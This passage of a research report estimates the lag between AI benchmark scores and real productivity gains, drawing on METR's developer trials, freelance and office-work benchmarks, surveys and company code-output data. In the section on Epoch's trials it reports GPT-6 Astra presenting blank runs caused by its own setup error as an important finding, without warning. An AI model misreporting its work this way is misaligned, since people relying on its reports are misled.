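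GPT-5's lag is known only as a minimum. Its practitioner-graded horizon of 2 minutes is shorter than the test horizon of every model in the experiment, so the matching date is some time before June 2024.

Other ways of converting the gap to months give different answers. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 18 to 19 months at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. That figure is higher because horizons on this benchmark rose unusually fast in late 2024, by nearly three doublings in eight months. Using the 24-point gap instead gives a shorter lag. Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% a year later, or 3.5 points a month. At that pace the maintainers' scores would make up 24 points in 7 months, or in 9 months if they rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the top scores. All of these estimates depend on the same reviews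 by the same four people, so their rough agreement on about a year is not independent confirmation.

METR warns that the horizons are unstable. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so fitting the curve means extrapolating beyond the data, and the benchmark records task length only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR trusts the finding that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but it doesn't trust the trend. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, and the maintainers' horizons in the table follow no steady trend, rising, falling twice and then rising again.

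The year also covers only the time from when models could pass the tests on a task of a given length to when they could satisfy a maintainer, on the first attempt and without help. This is not the whole software lag as defined at the start, because developers might benefit from AI sooner, since they can repair a patch, or later, since they have to check it.

### Office work and freelance projects

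Programs can seldom grade work outside software, so researchers who want a realistic score have to pay people to judge it. GDPval does this for office work. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' notes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched human experts on GDPval.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses almost the same rule for success. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. But its 240 projects are commissions that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, with a 3D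 model and realistic images in two colours of gold. GPT-5.2's automation rate was 2.5%.

The same model equalled experts on GDPval but failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People judged the work on both benchmarks, so automated grading can't explain the gap. A difference in realism probably explains some of it. Brand and Burnham point out that experts devised GDPval's tasks, whereas the Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from real projects. But many of those freelance projects also require a model to operate graphical programs for drawing or editing video, which models do badly and which accountants and lawyers rarely need to do. The 2.5% success rate is therefore not GDPval's score corrected for realism.

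When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Fable 5's score amounts to 38 of 240 projects.

Some of that rise is due to better elicitation. The newer models worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours a project. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out, which was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. When the index was released, Scale AI found that 35.7% of the failed submissions included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos or empty folders. A critic and more time can fix such problems, but they may do less about the 45.6% of failed submissions in which the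 work was simply below what a client would accept.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges, and the result counts against correcting benchmark scores by a fixed amount. It built an automated judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two models not used in the calibration.

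| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the new models' performance two- to threefold. In one project, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file, and agents are still poor at using 3D software. A forecaster who had measured the judge's error on the older models would have found almost none, and would then have badly overestimated the new ones.

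The gap on the Remote Labor Index also can't be converted into months, as it roughly could for software. Time horizons only work if models fail more often on jobs that take people longer, and on these projects success didn't fall with length at all. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

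### Epoch tests models on its own work

Epoch AI has tried a smaller version of the same idea, in which staff judge whether they would use a model's work themselves. In the first trial, in February 2026, no model did any of Anson Ho's three tasks well enough. Ho also predicted when models would succeed.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
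| Write an article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

Ho based two of these forecasts on trends. Based on METR's time horizons, Ho expected models to handle tasks that take a person about a day by the end of 2026, and thought the interface would take a person several days. The publishing forecast used time horizons for screen-based work, which were far shorter but growing about as fast. Ho saw no clear trend for the article, and Epoch AI calls the method "vibes-based forecasting". Ho found writing the article easier than building the web page, but expected models to take longer to learn to write the article. How hard a task is for people may therefore be a poor guide to the order in which fields will benefit.

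In October Epoch widened the trial to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, then made one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on average.

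That doesn't mean 65% of the work was done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models may have picked up the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about those models. Its report gives no warning of the mistake, so an employee who took over the work would have to notice it themselves.

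Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, before the final count because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks makes sense in a test of what models still can't do, but it creates a selection effect. If researchers remove each task once models master it, the average score can stay low for years while AI does more and more of the job.

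A further round in November included newer models, and Hong reports that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the tasks and graders were the same as in October, Claude's average rose by 17 points and GPT's did not change. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to use them as graders.

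Yet the two leaders were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). METR's maintainers had found a similar split in 2025, when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly close by the tests but were at 2 and 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. The score gap evidently depends on both the field and how a company trains its models, so an estimate based on one company's models can be off by many months for another's.

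If the lag for office work is measured from GPT-5.2's parity on GDPval to the first model that meets Epoch's employee standard, it had lasted 11 months by November 2026 and was not over. That standard is strict, because it requires work that a person doesn't have to correct. A model that meets 82% of the requirements may save its user hours or waste them. Which it does can't be determined by grading alone, and would take an experiment in which people do the work with and without the model.

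## Randomized trials with software developers

Randomized trials measure uplift directly because researchers randomly assign which people or tasks get AI help. They ran such trials with developers before models did well on SWE-bench, and the first trials found gains.

### Early gains, mostly for less experienced developers

In 2022, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that less experienced participants gained more. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 21% to 89% according to Lijo. The task also suited the model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code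 that models train on. A later trial at Google, also on a task set by the researchers, found a time saving of 21%. It had 96 participants, all full-time engineers, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026).

Companies also ran trials on their developers' ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues, combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

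The results for single companies are even less certain. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by the same team, which counted pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit for review. Developers with Copilot submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. But *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that analysis among the field experiments that found no significant change. Counting pull requests could also overstate the gain if developers with AI split the same work into more pieces.

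In the combined data, less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. *One Developer Is All You Need* adds that senior developers who knew their codebase got little or no measurable speedup. Models were already helping some developers before any system could resolve even a quarter of SWE-bench, since trials had by then measured gains on simple tasks and for junior staff.

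Developers who are new to the code don't always gain from AI, though. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers had to learn an unfamiliar library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library.

A time saving would also be worth less if the code were harder to work with later. Borg (2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and other developers then built on their code without AI. Borg found no significant difference between the code written with AI and the code written without it.

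### METR's trial in early 2025

To measure experts on real work, METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work the project needed, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because METR fixed the list before the coin flips, nobody could look more productive by cutting the work into smaller pieces.

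On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

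The size of the slowdown depends on the method. In the raw averages, AI tasks took 34% longer, but random assignment happened to give AI to tasks that developers already expected to be longer. The 19% figure corrects for this and describes the typical task. Lijo re-analysed the data and calculated that total working hours rose by 24% after the same correction. That figure is higher because times varied more with AI, and a few very long tasks add a lot to the total. When Lijo used a stricter method for samples with so few developers, the interval for the typical task was −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero.

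So the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is moderately strong at best. There is much stronger evidence against a large speedup, since even the stricter interval excludes an average time saving of more than a fraction of a percent. AI could still have helped with many individual tasks. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

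### Why experienced developers got slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Three of them concern context: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with, as we would expect if the models lacked context that the developers had.

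The fourth explanation is that the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. The fifth explanation is that developers overestimated how useful AI was, so they may have kept using it even when it slowed them down.

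The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Both findings are evidence against critics' common explanation that the developers were too inexperienced with Cursor. Becker and colleagues also found little sign that cheating, outdated models or an unfamiliar editor explained the result. Each of these comparisons splits a small sample, so none is strong evidence alone.

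It is less clear whether developers did more work per task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, which could mean more thorough work or just wordier code. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

The sole active maintainer of jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, did 19 of the tasks and described them afterwards. The AI agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions for tests, although the neighbouring folders were full of examples. With a refined prompt, it would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong and need a restart. When asked to implement a newer part of CSS, the standard for styling web pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that the standard doesn't contain, because older parts have such constants. Two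 of the maintainer's AI tasks were forecast to take 30 minutes and one hour, but each took over four hours. Some of the tasks without AI also missed their forecasts badly, so these two cases prove little by themselves.

Another participant, who worked on the code of a web forum, had often lost time when using AI by looking at social media while it ran and staying there long after it had finished. This happened much less during the trial. Distraction may still have slowed other participants, since the screen recordings show that developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI.

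### Believed and measured speedup

Before starting the trial's tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Measurements showed that AI had increased their time by 19%, so they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points even after hours of using it.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, even though they misjudged how AI would affect how long they took. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

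Outside experts made less accurate predictions. METR described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accuracy. On average, the economists expected a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. They knew how experienced the developers were and what kind of projects they worked on, which was enough information to expect a smaller effect.

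Work with AI may feel faster because it takes less effort. Some developers told Becker and colleagues that it took less effort, and the jsdom maintainer enjoyed turning repetitive tests into a game of getting the agent to do everything, but doubted that it saved any time. If people judge their productivity partly by how tired they are at the end of the day, they will think AI sped them up even when measured times show no speedup.

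The same pattern appears across the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found that results based on opinion were mostly positive, while objective measurements and statistically tested results were neutral or negative much more often. The studies used 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in total, typically about five per study, so Wittig and colleagues did not try to calculate an average effect.

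Estimating the lag from developers' beliefs would therefore have put the date when AI became useful too early. If asked in spring 2025 whether AI was useful yet, these 16 developers would have said it was saving them a fifth of their time.

### A follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can work on a task for a long time without help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

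Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. The difference between 19% slower and 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors, on the simplifying assumption that the two trials are independent, and chance would not usually produce a difference that large. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the group.

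The new developers gained less, which is odd because some of their projects were smaller and younger, so missing context should have mattered less. However, the difference between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

METR doesn't trust these figures as a measure of how much AI was helping. More developers than before stayed out of the trial, saying they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

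Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the two big tasks out, the trial will show no speedup.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers running several agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some of these problems bias the results in a clearer direction than others.

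| Problem in the follow-up | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI stay out | Too small |
| Developers keep back tasks that they want AI for | Too small |
| Lower pay | Too small, because it worsens the first two problems |
| Developers leave some no-AI tasks unfinished | Too small, if they give up on the longest ones |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Too small if they count the waiting time, too large if they forget time spent supervising |
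| The finished work differs in quality with and without AI | Could go either way |

METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than measured, and that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That conclusion partly relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. TFD (2026) tested this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, using the tasks that developers did submit. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

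The developers' expectations seem somewhat informative, though the 12% may be too high because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the large difference it produced. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have had some of the largest gains, which gave an overall speedup of about 20%. Since nobody has data on the missing work, this is only a rough guess at how much the selection effects could matter.

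The first trial probably had some of the same bias. The developer from the web forum had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended projects that were hard to describe in advance. It is unclear how much of the 19% slowdown this explains, so the real change between the trials could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

### Comparing models with each other

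If people refuse to work without AI, a trial can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. The pilot randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

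This design avoids two of the follow-up's problems, because nobody has to give up AI and participants can't hold back the tasks that suit it best. But it doesn't measure uplift, because no group worked without AI. The result still implies that working with Fable 5 was faster than working without AI on this task, unless Opus 4.6 made people take more than 1.8 times as long as they would have without AI. METR's first trial found a far smaller slowdown than that, with much weaker models.

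The task favours AI, though. Running time is easy to measure, so people can see at once whether a suggestion worked, and they don't need to know the unwritten rules of a ten-year-old project. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly models are improving than of how much they help a maintainer.

### What trials can say about the lag

Trials measured gains on simple tasks and for junior developers so early that usefulness may not have lagged behind SWE-bench scores. For experts working on their own projects, the first METR trial indicates that the lag lasted beyond the spring of 2025, at least with the models and tools they were using. The follow-up suggests the lag had ended by early 2026 but can't confirm this.

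A trial is also likely to show the lag ending later than it did, because it can't detect a small gain. Lijo estimates that a trial like METR's first one would reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. To detect a 10% effect, it would need about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. AI could therefore save experts a tenth of their time for months while trials of the usual size kept finding no significant effect.

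As AI improves, it becomes harder to keep a control group that works without it. The developers who benefit most are the first to refuse, so the trial increasingly measures those who benefit least. The measured speedup can then stay small while the real one grows, which makes the lag between benchmark scores and usefulness appear to continue after it has ended.

The refusals show that developers value AI, since they turned down $50 an hour rather than do without it, but they don't prove that AI has become useful. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average. Developers may refuse because AI saves them time, because it makes the work more pleasant, or because they wrongly believe it speeds them up.

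METR has proposed several ways around this, each with a drawback. Higher pay and shorter experiments would make more people willing to work without AI, but shorter experiments leave less time to observe ordinary work. Assigning a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but it would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to work entirely without AI. METR is also using surveys, including one with separate questions about speed and the value of the work (METR, 2026).

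Researchers can still recruit a proper control group in fields where people don't yet depend on AI. If they wait until practitioners are sure that AI helps, too few may agree to work without it.

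## Surveys and output records, and how long the software lag lasted

Where trials are hard to run, researchers can ask people how much AI helps them, estimate time savings from records of their sessions with AI, or count the code they produce. These methods are cheaper than trials and can cover new models sooner. But none of them involves randomly assigning people to work without AI, and most of them probably make AI look more useful than it is.

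### Value and speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly academics, software engineers and researchers. It asked separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value means how much more people produce of what they, their team or their managers care about.

Gains in speed and gains in value can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a project website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speed gain is 3.9 times. But the researcher would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website does little for the project, the week was worth about as much as it would have been without AI.

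The median reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on how METR worded the value question. In one version, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. In another, it asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have thought more about AI than most or had unusual views on it. METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They knew that developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed and may have corrected for this, which is the explanation METR weakly favours. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR examined seven respondents who reported value gains of 10 times or more in at least two answers. Two of them had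 public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The median respondent to METR's survey recalled a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was making their tasks take 19% longer, so that they worked 0.84 times as fast. If survey respondents overestimated by the same factor in 2026, the reported gain of 2 times would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. That correction may be too large, because the trial studied experts working on their own projects and most survey respondents do other work.

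Another survey found the opposite trend. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in the software company Atlassian's yearly survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Models improved over that year, so the real savings probably didn't fall that far. Developers may have become more realistic, or the survey may have reached different people. Either would make trends in self-reports a poor way to date the end of the lag.

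### Time savings in transcripts

METR also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which it collected from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR had GPT-5 estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. To estimate the time people actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

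The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents working at once, while the others mostly ran one at a time. In METR's trials, developers did one task at a time, so the results may leave out some of what people gain by running agents in parallel. But people may also use the extra capacity for less important work.

METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because GPT-5 tended to overestimate how long the work would take by hand. GPT-5's estimate was higher than a person's in most of the 34 cases METR checked. The staff also specialise in the tasks they do, so they would have needed less time than a typical experienced engineer. AI also makes some work easy enough to be worth doing. One staff member would have skipped about half of a sample of eight code changes without AI.

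The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose someone spends four hours coding with Claude Code, which makes them four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, a gain of 2.5 times. But if they also spent four hours coding and four in meetings before they had AI, that old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.6 times. The lower figure is closer to the gain in value if the extra code is worth little.

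### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic said the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

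In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's total output. Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model of how different inputs combine:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β, and the multiplier would be only about 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time on code.

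The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other work, such as planning experiments. If code is of little use without more planning, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to planning, and could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code can easily replace other work, they would have spent nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the same rise. For an eightfold rise, the limited usefulness of extra code in the first case almost offsets the larger speedup, so Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions.

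A more serious objection is that the new code may be worth less per line, because AI often writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when developers could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 times, and the gain in output to about 2.1 times. The gain in output would be slightly lower still if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, as Kwa thinks likely.

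People also produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa has seen METR staff use AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5 times, and the same formula would give a gain in output of about 1.6 times.

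Kwa replies to the first objection by noting that code output at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from concise human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of it. This answers the concern about length well, but the concern about value less well, because people may write more and more code of little use as it gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

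Even that would not make Anthropic's AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt under which a gain of 2.8 times per researcher would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

### Newer figures from Anthropic

Counts of code changes have risen even faster since then. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Rojas, 2026, *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*). Agents can submit small changes around the clock, so the twelvefold rise in merges doesn't show that Anthropic got twelve times as much done.

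A better method is to follow the same people over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' output rose as they adopted agents. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly with 74 who had not. The first group added much more code after they started, and engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code.

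That is some evidence against the idea that the extra code is bad. It is weaker evidence that the code is valuable, because people may leave an unused tool in place. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, and may have started when they had a lot of code to write.

Wilmers and colleagues found that people's attention now limits how much agents can do. By August, agents that employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. The share of employees' sessions spent managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. This fits the earlier argument that checking and delegation take up more of the work as models improve.

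Anthropic has also said that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure describes who does the work, and people could hand a quarter of it to Claude without getting more done overall.

### More code without more finished software

Anthropic is a poor guide to other companies because it makes the tools and its staff use them unusually heavily. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026, when the company was introducing command-line coding agents. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months of the study, so it was more than brief enthusiasm for a new tool. However, merged pull requests can vary widely in value.

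The broadest study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), also looks at whether companies finish more software. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. Companies adopted AI at different times, often because legal and security approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared how work changed at early adopters with how it changed at companies that adopted later or not at all.

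| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

The results for agents rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether companies were finishing the same number of tasks but making each one bigger, and found no sign of this. The bottleneck was review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

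Kwa's formula predicts that if coding is half the work, 30% more code will raise output by about 14%, which is slightly too large to fit the data. If we use commits instead, which rose 20%, the predicted rise is about 10%, which is consistent with the data. So companies may have made a small gain that the study could not detect. The formula also assumes that other work stays the same, but here the extra code made review harder.

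The figures are averages over whole companies, including people who never used the tools, so keen users may have gained much more. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar result for developers who use AI. They write much more code than developers who don't, while the amount of new software they release increases by less.

National statistics are even harder to interpret. Two Federal Reserve economists found that US employment in programming-heavy jobs has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after allowing for slow growth in the industries that employ programmers (Crane and Soto, 2026, *AI and Coder Employment*). But employment can't show when AI became useful, because a useful tool could lead companies to hire fewer programmers or, by making software cheaper, to hire more. The slowdown is also measured from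 before SWE-bench existed, when few people would say that models were helping experts much.

### The lag in months

The table below gives the lag from three scores on SWE-bench Verified to three possible end points. The first end point is the date when experienced developers probably began to save time with AI on their own projects. It most likely falls between June 2025, up to which METR's first trial measured a slowdown, and February 2026, when Becker and colleagues thought developers were probably getting more from AI than a year earlier. The lags to the other two end points are censored, so the table gives only their minimum length.

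| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Experienced developers probably save time | Companies measurably finish more software | A METR trial shows a significant gain for experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (August 2024) | 10 to 18 months | More than 19 months | More than 28 months |
| About half (January 2025) | 5 to 13 months | More than 14 months | More than 23 months |
| Three quarters (August 2025) | 6 months at most, perhaps none | More than 7 months | More than 16 months |

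For experienced developers, a reasonable central estimate of the lag is about a year, if a benchmark score of a third to a half counts as strong. The estimate could be off by six months either way, or by more if the follow-up trial's result was due to chance. METR's re-grading of patches also gave a lag of about a year, though only for models working without help.

The second column of lags counts up to March 2026, when Chen and Stratton's data end. If companies still were not finishing measurably more software in December 2026, the lag from August 2024 would be over two years. The lag could also have ended earlier but gone undetected, because the study's results are consistent with a gain of up to 12%.

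The last column counts up to December 2026 and probably exaggerates the lag the most, because METR can no longer easily recruit developers to work without AI. If only this kind of proof counts, the lag has lasted more than two years.

The lag that began in August 2024 would shrink to seven months or less if people's own estimates marked its end, because survey respondents recalled a gain for March 2025.

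### Whether the lag was systematic

The re-graded patches, METR's first trial and Chen and Stratton's company records all showed AI to be less useful than scores, forecasts or code counts suggested. The three results come from different methods, and the last comes from researchers outside METR, so a flaw in one study can't explain them all.

The length of the lag was much less regular. In the re-grading experiment, it ranged from 6 or 7 months for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than 13 for GPT-5. Software is also only one field, which has gone through this change once, and much of the evidence on experts comes from maintainers of a few open-source projects. A forecaster can learn from the software case which way to adjust a benchmark score, but gets only one rough estimate of how many months to add.

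The lag also differed by experience. Less experienced developers had no lag on simple tasks by any of the starting points in the table, while experts working on their own code had a lag of about a year. Experience with AI may shorten the lag, since respondents to METR's survey who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. But people who benefit from AI are more likely to keep using it, which could produce the same pattern. Respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but agents for only seven, so many of them were still learning.

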